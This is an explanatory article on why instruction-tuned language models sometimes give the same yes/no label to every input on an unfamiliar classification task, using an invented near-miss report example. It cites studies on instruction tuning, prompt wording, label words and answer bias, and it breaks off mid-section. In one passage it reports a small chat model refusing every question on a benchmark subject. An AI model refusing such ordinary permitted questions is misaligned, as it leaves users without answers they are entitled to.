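# Why instruction-tuned language models can give the same answer to every input on an unfamiliar yes/no task

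## Instruction tuning, zero-shot yes/no questions and label collapse

Label collapse is a failure in which a language model used as a classifier gives the same label to all or nearly all inputs, regardless of their content. An analyst can use such a model to classify a collection of documents without labelling any data first, by attaching the same question to each document and counting the answers. This works well on many tasks. On others, especially those that differ greatly from the tasks in the model's training, almost all the answers are "yes" or almost all are "no". Each answer is well-formed on its own, so the fault is visible only across the whole collection.

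In an invented example, a company keeps 1,000 maintenance reports, 100 of which describe a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but didn't. The *prevalence*, the share of inputs whose correct answer is "yes", is 10%. A safety engineer sends the reports to a language model one at a time, each followed by the question "Does this report describe a near miss? Answer yes or no." The *yes rate*, the share of inputs to which the model answers "yes", is zero. The model answers "no" both to a report of a crane hook falling beside a worker and to a report of a changed light bulb.

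### What instruction tuning adds to a language model

To build a large language model, developers first split a huge collection of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and train a neural network to predict the next token from the ones before it. This stage is called pretraining. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, describes it as repeatedly making predictions and adjusting the network's numerical weights to reduce the error.

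Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so a model that has only been pretrained may continue a request instead of answering it. When Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave their pretrained model the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". Their paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, addresses this with *instruction tuning*, which is further training on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its correct response. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates by hand for each, and trained a model with 137 billion weights on the result, naming the tuned model FLAN. The set of tasks, phrasings and answers used in instruction tuning is called the *tuning mixture*.

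One of the 62 datasets, BoolQ, consists of passages with yes/no questions about them. One record has a passage on how to acquire Canadian citizenship and a question about whether having a Canadian grandfather is enough. FLAN's version gives the passage, then the question prefixed with "Can we conclude that", then the heading OPTIONS with "no" and "yes" listed under it. The correct response is the single word "no". Training on such a record shifts the model's weights so that the correct word becomes more probable after that kind of prompt.

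*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar project, which produced the model T0. Its 36 prompt writers wrote templates for datasets such as those for natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These datasets label each pair of sentences 0, 1 or 2. A template turns the pair into a question that asks whether the second sentence is true if the first is, and turns the three numbers into "yes", "maybe" and "no". Each of these is a *label word*, a word that stands for a class in the model's answer. The choice of label words is a convention, so the engineer could have asked for "1" and "0", or for "incident" and "routine".

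Both teams kept whole kinds of task out of the mixture, tested the tuned model on them with instructions alone, and reported gains on many of them. Prompting a model with an instruction and no worked examples is called *zero-shot prompting*, while including a few worked examples is called few-shot prompting. The engineer's question about near misses is zero-shot, and it relies on the tuning carrying over to a task that may never have appeared in the mixture.

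FLAN and T0 are older models, and developers now add more training stages after instruction tuning. Türkoğlu describes one that uses people's rankings of answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, report a rapid shift toward pipelines that combine training on example answers with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and training favours those that earn a reward. These stages also affect how a model words its replies and how readily it refuses, so a current model may open with something other than a bare "yes" or "no".

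### How a yes/no answer comes about

For each report, four things happen.

1. The engineer's software joins the report and the question into one text, the prompt, and usually adds a marker that opens the model's turn.
2. The network processes the prompt and computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. "Yes" and "no" get scores, and so do "The", "Sure" and many thousands of others.
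3. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The software picks the most probable token and prints it. (It can also draw a token at random according to the probabilities, but classifiers usually run with that randomness at or near zero.)

Provided that one of the two label words comes out on top, the answer depends only on which of them has the higher probability. A single number captures the comparison. The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

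log-odds = ln [ P("yes") / P("no") ] = logit("yes") − logit("no")

The model answers "yes" when this quantity is above zero and "no" when it is below zero. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, use the same quantity, which they call "separation". They point out that the second equality is exact because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels.

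Suppose that for the report of the falling hook the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The log-odds is ln(0.30/0.60), or about −0.7. For the light bulb, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.90, giving a log-odds of about −3.8. The engineer sees "no" both times, so the printed answers don't show the large difference in log-odds. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns models that grade reasoning, similarly describes a YES or NO verdict as a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the underlying probability.

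"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space before it are often different tokens, and a model can also express agreement with "Correct" or "Indeed". Wei and colleagues listed the permitted options in the prompt because the word "yes" gets a lower probability when the probability of an affirmative answer is spread over many wordings. *Auditing the Judge* addresses this during scoring by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that count as YES, doing the same for NO, and dividing the YES total by the sum of the two. For the falling hook, with one token on each side, that gives 0.30/0.90, or one third. A value of one half corresponds to a log-odds of zero.

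Comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" always produces an answer, even where the model would have written neither word. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) calls this a "forced read". A forced read can often differ from the written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave chat models multiple-choice survey questions and compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option in the model's written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, and in 13.3% for the version with 70 billion, partly because some replies opened with "Sure" or were refusals. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the log-odds can still be measured at the point where it gives its verdict, but by then the reasoning is part of the text the model is continuing and may already have determined the answer.

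### What counts as label collapse

Guo and Yuan define label collapse as a model giving the same label regardless of the query. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words, 200 queries at a time. With "yes" and "no" as the label words and eight solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base answered "yes" to every query. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing left to right. They answered "yes" to between 46% and 57% of the same balanced set. When the pair was "circle" and "square", all five collapsed to "circle". Collapse therefore depends on the combination of model, label words and prompt. These rates come from small models with few-shot prompts, so they do not carry over to zero-shot use of a large model.

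*Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) reports a zero-shot test of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a fair example of an unfamiliar task. The model had to answer 1 if a verb such as "give" formed an idiomatic unit with its noun in a Turkish sentence (as in giving someone inspiration), and 0 if the verb was literal (giving someone a pen) or the sentence was unrelated. Of the 147 sentences, 49 were idiomatic, and the model identified none of them. It was right on 95 of the other 98, so at most three of its 147 answers were 1. Its accuracy was 64.6%, slightly below the 66.7% it would have scored by answering 0 every time.

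Several other patterns look like collapse in a table of results, most commonly a bias toward one label. Suppose the engineer's model had answered "yes" to 180 reports, including 90 of the 100 near misses. It would be answering "yes" too readily, but its answers would clearly depend on the reports. Guo and Yuan use "drift" only for a skewed yes rate with accuracy still well above chance, and they set numerical thresholds to separate it from collapse. Their query sets contained equal numbers of each class, which makes a skew easy to see. If only 10% of cases are positive, a perfect classifier answers "no" 900 times in 1,000, so a count that skewed is not evidence of a fault.

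A model that refuses every question also gives the same response to every input, but this is a different failure because the model has assigned no label. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused every question in "moral scenarios", a subject in a standard knowledge test. If a script counts every reply without the word "yes" as a "no", it will record refusals as negatives, and the engineer will look for a bias that does not exist.

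Answers outside the label set can mislead in the same way. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text annotation, found that the share of outputs fitting no valid category was at or near zero for most pairs of model and task, but reached 34.4% for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, on a fake-news task. A script can also misread a valid answer. Guo and Yuan give the example of "toxic", which some models write as two tokens, "to" and "xic", so a script that checks only the first token will not recognise it. They therefore read the full text of each answer, and they counted invalid answers separately from the two labels. The engineer should do both before diagnosing label collapse.

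The similar terms *model collapse* and *mode collapse* refer to other problems. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe model collapse as the decline of generative models over successive generations as more of their training data comes from earlier models. *Position* (2025) counts at least eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, one of which is sometimes called "mode collapse".

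In current work on language models, *mode collapse* usually means a lack of variety, as when a model asked for a poem ten times writes nearly the same one each time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) applies the term when a model's outputs for one prompt resemble each other more than the target outputs do, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as a side effect of the training that follows pretraining. Label collapse is a different problem, since a classifier should repeat its answer when it is given the same report again. It occurs when the classifier gives one answer to many different reports.

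### Two explanations for the same column of answers

Two different models could have produced the engineer's thousand "no"s. In one, the log-odds of "yes" is near −2 for every report, and the small variations have nothing to do with near misses. In the other, it ranges from about −4 for light bulbs to −0.7 for the falling hook, with near misses mostly at the upper end, but every value is below zero. The central question about label collapse is whether the model fails to distinguish near misses from other reports, or distinguishes them but still answers "no" to both. The engineer can test this by measuring whether the scores separate the two groups. Separation would not prove that the model understands the task, because it might come from a shallow cue such as the word "fell".

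If the scores separate the near misses from the other reports, lowering the cut-off below zero would recover many of the near misses without changing the model. If they do not, no cut-off will help, and the engineer needs a better question, labelled examples or another model.

There is evidence that a model's scores can still carry information when its answers have collapsed. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) includes zero-shot tests in which models scored patients for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, with 0.5 as the threshold for a positive prediction. In each setting, Qwen3-8B scored at most two patients at or above the threshold, all false positives, and scored every true case below it. Its predictions were useless, but its scores kept some ability to rank patients, and the study attributes the failure to the scale of the scores. However,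 Guo and Yuan found that some of their collapsed models kept information about the query in the log-odds and others kept none, so the printed answers are not enough to determine which is true for a given model and task.

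## Judging whether the model's tuning prepares it for the task

Instruction tuning carries over to some new tasks much better than to others. Before sending 1,000 reports to a model, the engineer would like to know how closely any task in the tuning mixture resembles the near-miss question. Developers of current commercial models do not publish their mixtures, so the engineer usually can't look this up. But controlled experiments on models with public mixtures show which differences between tuning tasks and new tasks tend to cause trouble, and how a user can check for them.

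### How a task can differ from the mixture

The smallest difference is in phrasing. A mixture may contain plenty of yes/no questions about whether a passage describes some kind of event, but none phrased as "Near miss or not?" The subject matter can also be new. T0's training mixture excluded non-English datasets and those that required special knowledge, such as biomedicine, so a report about crane rigging would probably have been unfamiliar to T0 even if the question were familiar.

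The labels may also have an unusual meaning. For example, a company's safety manual might count an event as a near miss only if someone was standing within two metres, which is narrower than the ordinary sense. Or the task may require a new kind of judgement. In sentiment tasks, a model judges the tone of a text, and in natural language inference, it judges whether a statement follows from the text. To recognise a near miss, it has to judge what could have happened, which the report may not mention.

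A task often differs from the model's tuning in several ways at once. Karakaş and Şimşek's test on idioms combined Turkish text, digits as label words and a fine grammatical distinction, so its result can't show which of them caused the problem.

### Results on held-out tasks

To measure how far tuning carries over to new tasks, researchers need a rule for what counts as unseen. Wei and colleagues sorted FLAN's 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test one cluster, they tuned a separate model on only the datasets outside it. When they tested natural language inference, they also left out paraphrase detection, because the two tasks are similar. Some earlier work had left out only the test dataset, so a model could be tuned on one set of reviews and tested on another.

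With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights and no instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets. That comparison uses whichever FLAN template did best on labelled development data. For someone with a single question and no labels, the average over templates is more relevant. The table gives that average for five held-out classification datasets, with the standard deviation across templates. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on each dataset's own labels.

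| Dataset | What the model must decide | Chance | FLAN, zero-shot | Trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 50.0 | 92.6 ± 1.7 | 97.5 |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 50.0 | 78.3 ± 7.9 | 92.5 |
| CB | Does the statement follow, contradict or neither? | 33.3 | 64.1 ± 14.7 | 93.6 |
| PAWS | Do two similarly worded sentences mean the same? | 50.0 | 61.5 ± 6.5 | 91.9 |
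| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 50.0 | 59.6 ± 4.9 | 96.9 |

FLAN's tuning excluded the whole cluster in every row, yet the scores range from ten points above guessing to nearly as good as a specially trained model's. Knowing that a task is missing from the mixture is therefore not enough to predict a failure.

Pretraining seems to explain part of the difference. Before instruction tuning, FLAN's pretrained model scored 51.0% on SST-2 with no examples in the prompt and 92.3% with five. It could already judge sentiment when shown examples, and after tuning it needed only the instruction. On QNLI, the untuned model scored only 55.7% even with examples, and it did not do much better after tuning. This suggests that tuning often helps a model use an ability it already has, and helps less when the ability is missing.

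The spread on CB matters most to someone with only one prompt. A template one standard deviation below the mean would score about 49%, while the template chosen on development data scored 83.9%. All the templates describe the same task, and an engineer who had written one could not tell whether it was good without labels. The CB figures are rough because the validation set has only 56 examples, so each one changes accuracy by 1.8 points.

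Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment with models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion weights. Tuning improved the two largest models' performance on held-out tasks but worsened the performance of models with 8 billion weights or fewer. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks may have used up the small models' entire capacity.

This is not a rule about size. The main T0 model, which has 11 billion weights, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four kinds of task that its training mixture excluded. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports gains on held-out tasks even for a version with 3 billion weights. The paper offers two possible reasons for the disagreement: T0's underlying model was pretrained differently, and its prompts were longer and more varied.

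The T0 team also examined how much the score depends on the prompt's wording. Tuning with an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding more datasets to the mixture did less to narrow the spread. The median rose on all five datasets in that comparison, but the first enlargement narrowed the spread on only one and the second on only two. A broader mixture can thus improve the typical score while still leaving a user with a poor result if the prompt is worded badly for the model.

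### The cost of unfamiliar wording

FLAN and T0 varied the task and the wording together. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) isolated the effect of wording by comparing instructions from each model's tuning data with 319 new ones. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote the new instructions as they would for their own use. The tasks came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and a small selection of BIG-bench tasks.

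Accuracy fell even though the new instructions were valid. The paper's text gives the average loss as over five points, but its results for the five models show overall losses of 2.2 to 5.6 points, which average about 3.8. The average loss was under one point on MMLU, about five points on yes/no and other two-way tasks, and about seven on tasks with more classes. T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, fell from 66.1% to 54.7% on the two-way tasks, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

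Sun and colleagues suggest that performance on MMLU suffered less because instructions for multiple-choice questions are similar to one another. They measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest familiar one in the model's internal representations, and the distances were smaller for MMLU. Using a larger model did not help within the range they tried. The gap for Flan-T5, a later family of models tuned on FLAN data, was no narrower at 11 billion weights than at 80 million.

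In one comparison, researchers gave Flan-T5 an instruction from its tuning data that belonged to a different task but asked for the same form of answer. On average over seven datasets, the model did better with this wrong but familiar instruction than with a correct but unfamiliar one. It must have been working out much of the task from the input, since the instruction described something else.

Familiar words in an instruction can also lower accuracy. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added harmless phrases such as "without generating unrelated text" to instructions for models tuned on FLAN templates. They then replaced "text" with nouns common in those templates, such as "questions" or "summaries". The meaning of the request hardly changed, but the MMLU accuracy of FLAN-UL2, with 20 billion weights, dropped from 53.1% to 33.3% on average. With "questions",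 the loss was 35.1 points. The smallest model, with 3 billion weights, lost only 1.3 points on average. Suzuki and colleagues counted only exact matches with the correct answer, so some of the loss may come from badly formed answers rather than wrong choices.

### What models take from an instruction

If a wrong instruction can do better than a right one, it is unclear what the model learned from instructions during tuning. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by tuning models on instructions they had damaged. They used a public collection with 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks, and a model with 770 million weights.

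One experiment reduced each classification task's definition to the list of permitted answers, removing any explanation of how to tell the classes apart. Models tuned and tested with these stripped definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones. Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with a misleading one, which had the right format but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, this also made almost no difference. At 200 items, the models with correct examples did slightly better.

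They then compared the tuned model with a program that picks one of the permitted answers at random:

| Method | Exact match on classification tasks |
|---|---|
| Model without instruction tuning | 12.8% |
| Random choice among the permitted answers | 42.6% |
| Tuned model, one training item per task | 43% |
| Tuned model, 200 training items per task | 52% |

Tuning on one item per task raised the score by 30 points, while the share of answers in the correct format rose from 27% to 97%. The random program, which always gets the format right, scored the same as the tuned model. Nearly all of the early gain could therefore have come from learning which answers were allowed. Learning the format doesn't explain the further gain of about nine points at 200 items, so the model had learned something more by then.

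These findings have limits. The prompts in the definition experiment also contained two worked examples, which may have made up for what was removed from the definitions. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion weights and none trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. They also point out that a pretrained model may already understand instructions to some extent.

FLAN provides contrary evidence. Wei and colleagues tuned a version on only inputs and outputs, without instructions, and its average over four held-out clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3, so the instructions clearly contributed something. But the loss was only 5.7 points for natural language inference, compared with 31 for answering factual questions from memory. When the input is a pair of sentences and the answer is one of a few labels, a model can apparently do much of the task without being told what it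 is.

Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this more directly in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using over 30 templates for natural language inference, a task left out of T0's tuning. Some templates described the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that...?"). Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or put an irrelevant sentence between the two texts. In zero-shot tests on RTE, the 3-billion-weight T0 did about as well with the misleading templates as with the proper ones. The 11-billion-weight T0 did worse with the extremely misleading templates, but not with the moderately misleading ones.

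T0++, which was tuned on the broadest mixture, was the only model whose accuracy differed reliably between proper instructions and every other category. But it scored 78% when it was asked whether the first text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the texts in RTE are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. When Webson and Pavlick also gave the models some training examples and varied the label words, the label words mattered far more than the template. An irrelevant template with "yes" and "no" often did much better than a correct one with "cat" and "dog".

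A high score here meant that the model had ignored the question and performed the usual task for that kind of input. The engineer faces the same risk. Given an incident report and a yes/no question, a model might in effect answer whether an accident happened, because that is a more common question about such texts. It would then answer "no" for every near miss.

#### Changing what the labels mean

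The label words can also be tested. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) used nine two-way classification datasets and told the model which word to use for each class. (The mapping from classes to label words is called a "verbalizer".) Some mappings were natural, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. Some were neutral, such as "lake" and "river". Others reversed the usual meaning, so that the model had to answer "negative" for a favourable review. The instructions were always explicit, so a careful person would have no difficulty following them.

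Small models did worse with neutral words than with natural ones, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 did almost equally well with both. But when Li and colleagues swapped the datasets' own class names, even GPT-4 averaged about the same as random guessing.

That average combines two different results. On the film reviews, GPT-4 lost only 5 points when the names were swapped. On SICK, an inference dataset, it lost 99 points, so it gave the wrong label almost every time. A model that guessed, or gave every item the same label, would have scored around 50% on a balanced set. To get nearly everything wrong, GPT-4 must have told the two classes apart and then used the label names in their usual sense. Asking the models to reason step by step helped a lot on inference, but GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points below its average with the natural names.

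Longer definitions have a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) attached definitions to the wrong labels and scored models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. GPT-4's score on an inference dataset fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. On posts about mental health it fell from 0.35 to 0.17, so the definitions had more influence in the specialised task. They conclude that models often rely on their own understanding of a label, particularly in general tasks. When the definitions were plainly contradictory, GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, but no other model did.

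#### Format without the criterion

These experiments suggest why a model can respond to an unfamiliar yes/no question in the correct format but give useless answers. During tuning, a model improves quickly by learning to answer yes/no questions with "yes" or "no". It improves further by learning how the texts in each training task relate to their answers. If every film review in the training mixture comes with a question about sentiment, the model can recognise the task from the review alone, and using the question would help it little. Such training doesn't require the model to judge a text by a criterion it hasn't seen before.

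On a new task, the model still answers with one of the two words, but the features that distinguish a near miss may hardly affect the log-odds. If the model generally prefers one word, the log-odds then fall on the same side of zero for every input, and it always gives the same answer. This could plausibly explain collapse, but the experiments measured accuracy, not the yes rate, so they do not show how often it happens. Collapse can also have other causes, including biases that the tuning itself adds.

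### Broader mixtures and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old, small or both, and larger, more varied tuning mixtures probably reduce the problem. FLAN's average on held-out tasks rose as Wei and colleagues added clusters of new kinds of task, and it had not levelled off at seven clusters. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%, but rewording the same tasks with more templates barely changed it.

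Instruction-tuning mixtures have grown since FLAN, which had about 620 templates. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a synthetic collection with 4.3 million distinct templates and about 1.08 billion instructions, with no template accounting for more than 0.09% of the total. A collection of that size is much more likely to contain a template similar to a near-miss question. It is harder to say how many kinds of judgement the templates cover, because many of them could require similar judgements.

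In *DIVE* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained models to use software tools and found that increasing the variety of tasks consistently improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than increasing their number did, even with a quarter of the data. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), small networks learned simple linear problems from examples in the prompt. Networks trained on a narrow range of problems learned a solution that failed outside that range, while those trained on a wide enough range learned one that worked on all the problems, including some almost opposite to those in training. These results support the general argument for varied training, but tool use and linear problems differ greatly from classifying reports, so they don't show how broad a training mixture has to be for this task.

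Varying the wording of prompts may matter more than FLAN's results suggested. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the prompts during fine-tuning markedly improved results on unseen versions of the instructions in a box-pushing puzzle and an arithmetic game. The paper argues that a model can ignore the content of a prompt that never changes, so varying the prompts makes the model use them.

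Two projects in content moderation apply this idea to the criterion itself. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model trained on policies that contradict one another, so that similar content violates one policy and is acceptable under another. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes pairs of training items with identical content, where the answer is "yes" to a question about one category and "no" to a question about a closely related one. A model can't get both items right from the content alone, so it can't learn to ignore the question, as it could if each dataset had one fixed question. A model trained this way is therefore a better candidate for a task with a user-defined criterion. Both projects were built for moderation, however, so incident reports would still be new subject matter for their models.

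The evidence on current general-purpose models is less clear. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), in a review of the field, states that tuned models still lose accuracy on valid phrasings they have not seen, but it cites Sun and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new measurement. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) argues that much of the sensitivity arises because prompts leave the task unclear. In its tests on Llama models, fuller instructions often raised accuracy and reduced the differences between prompts, though not on every dataset. Some of what looks like weak generalisation therefore comes from unclear prompts, which the user can improve.

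The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, and their error rates on these tests are probably lower. But their tuning mixtures are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a given task is new to them. Success on a common benchmark may reflect training on similar tasks, so it is weak evidence that a model can apply a company's own definition of a near miss.

### Checks on a small labelled sample

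An engineer who can't inspect the mixture can still test the model on the task. A sample of 30 near misses and 30 other reports is enough for a first look. If 10% of reports are near misses, finding 30 means reading about 300 reports chosen at random. Searching for words like "almost" would be quicker, but it would fill the sample with easy cases.

The simplest check is to ask the question in several ways. An engineer can easily copy Sun and colleagues' method by having several coworkers each write an instruction without seeing the others'. The versions should differ in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of change in tests of five chat models on 120 tasks. If the model finds most of the near misses and passes over most of the other reports with every version, the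 wording is unlikely to be a serious problem. If it finds none with two of the versions, its performance on this task is sensitive to wording. The best version's score will overstate its performance, as the gap between 83.9% and 64.1% on CB shows, so a fair estimate requires testing it on new reports.

Another check is to change the label words. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a study of models as coders of political texts, proposes two ways to do this: replacing the labels with uninformative ones, or pairing each label with a different label's definition. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did worse under both. For a yes/no question, the engineer can swap the labels by writing "Answer *no* if the report describes a near miss and *yes* if it does not". The table shows what four imaginary models would do with the 60 reports.

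| Behaviour of the model | "Yes" answers, original instruction | "Yes" answers, swapped instruction | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the criterion and the new meanings | 27 near misses, 3 others | 3 near misses, 27 others | 90%, 90% |
| Applies the criterion but keeps the usual meanings | 27 near misses, 3 others | 27 near misses, 3 others | 90%, 10% |
| Always answers "no" | none | none | 50%, 50% |
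| Always chooses "not a near miss" | none | all 60 | 50%, 50% |

The model in the second row fails the swap, but it may still be usable with the ordinary labels, as GPT-4 was on SICK. Its failure matters only if the task depends on an unusual meaning. The last two models have both collapsed, one always giving the same word and the other always choosing the same class. Testing with the original instruction alone would not distinguish them.

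If the company's definition is narrower than the ordinary one, the sample should include reports on which the two disagree. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), which audits models used for annotation, explains that ordinary accuracy can't show whether a model followed a label's name or its definition when both lead to the same answer. For example, a hook that falls ten metres from the nearest worker is a near miss in everyday language but not under the manual's two-metre rule. A dozen reports like that are a better test of whether the model is using the definition than a hundred on which the two definitions agree.

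The engineer can also test the model by keeping the reports fixed and changing the question, as *Shieldstral* does in training. The engineer can ask the model whether each report describes an injury, then compare the answers with those to the near-miss question. If the answers match for nearly every report, including the 30 near misses, the model is probably answering the more familiar question both times.

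Sixty reports are enough to reveal a collapse but too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the model finds 24 of the 30 near misses, its true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. The result also applies only to the model version tested, and a provider may change the tuning mixture between versions without saying so.

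## Wording the question and choosing the answer format

The engineer who wrote the prompt "Does this report describe a near miss? Answer yes or no" made several choices that have nothing to do with near misses. "Yes" stands for the rare class, the question is phrased positively, "yes" comes before "no", the answer is a word instead of a letter or a rating, and the model answers without reasoning first. Each choice can change how often the model answers "yes" to the same reports.

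### Which class "yes" stands for

The engineer could instead ask whether a report is routine, so that "no" marks the unusual ones. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried this kind of reversal on 213 news headlines. They told five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as a survey respondent with a given background, and asked either whether a headline was positive or whether it was negative. The models judged 23.2% of headlines positive when "yes" meant positive, and 59.3% when "no" did.

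"Yes" was the rarer answer both times, at 23.2% for the first question and 40.7% for the second. The instructions allowed only two classes, so each headline should get one "yes" between the two questions, and the rates should add up to 100%. They add up to 63.9%, so at least 36% of headlines must have got "no" to both questions. Some headlines are neutral, and a person might reasonably answer "no" twice for those.

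If a model tends to answer "no", the class that "yes" stands for determines which mistakes it makes. The model will label near misses as routine if "yes" means a near miss, and routine reports, such as those about light bulbs, as near misses if "yes" means routine. The second mistake is usually less harmful because a person can remove the routine reports. But the engineer can't assume that the model favors "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models strongly favor "yes" and others strongly favor "no".

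### Positive and negated wording

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models, using 7,595 questions about legal texts. They came from nine two-way tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun put every question in five ways, which makes 37,975 variations. For the task of spotting definitions, the five were:

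| Phrasing | Question | Answer that means "definition" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What type of sentence is this? | "Definition" (the alternative is "Other") |
| Yes/no | Is the sentence defining a term? | "Yes" |
| Agreement | Do you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | "Yes" |
| Negated agreement | Don't you agree that the sentence is defining a term? | Unclear |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term? | "No" |

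The next table gives the English results for four of the phrasings. Each count is out of 3,394 answers.

| Model | Neutral: second option | Yes/no: "no" | Agreement: "no" | Disagreement: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 269 |
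| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,476 |

Asking the yes/no question instead of the neutral one raised the number of "no"-equivalent answers by 31% to 203%, and asking "Don't you agree" raised it by 21% to 148%. Braun reports that four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, and concludes that the models lean toward the word "no" regardless of its meaning.

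The disagreement question provides weaker evidence than it appears to, because Braun compares its "no" answers with the second option of the neutral question, although *not* disagreeing corresponds to the first. A model that answered the agreement and disagreement questions consistently would say "no" to exactly one of them for each text, so its "no" counts for the two questions would add up to 3,394. GPT-4o's add up to 3,453. The other four models' totals are between 2,374 and 2,712, so they said "yes" more often than "no" across the two questions.

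The neutral format also had a strong bias on some tasks. One task asked whether a contract clause caps a party's liability, and 623 of the 1,246 clauses did. GPT-4o chose "Cap" 1,226 times when offered "Cap" or "Uncapped", but said "yes" only 214 times when asked the yes/no question. Switching to yes/no therefore added 1,012 negative answers on this task. The net increase across all seven English tasks was 880, so GPT-4o gave 132 fewer negative answers on the other six combined.

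In a smaller task, the models judged whether a clause stops one party from soliciting the other's customers. When the options were "Restricted" and "Unrestricted", all five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses. This complete label collapse gave 50% accuracy. The yes/no wording raised accuracy to between 94% and 98%.

Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The yes/no question raised Mistral's count of German "no"s by 220% but lowered GPT-4o's by 24%. Braun tested only legal texts. Each task also had only one prompt per condition, so the effect of a format can't be separated from the quirks of that prompt, such as the choice between "Cap" and "Uncapped".

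### The order of the options

In a prompt that ends "answer yes or no", "no" is the last option and usually means a negative verdict. A model that answers "no" too often could be biased towards the word, the last position or the negative verdict. A dispute about moral dilemmas shows how to distinguish these biases.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on dilemmas from psychology research and from Reddit. Most of the models, unlike the people, were biased toward "no", so their advice could flip with the wording. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, opposite wordings of the Reddit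 questions produced an average yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, accepts that the bias exists and asks what it consists of. The experiment used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, and changed one feature at a time in balanced pairs:

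- **The verb.** One question asks whether the model approves of an action and the other whether it opposes it. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers.
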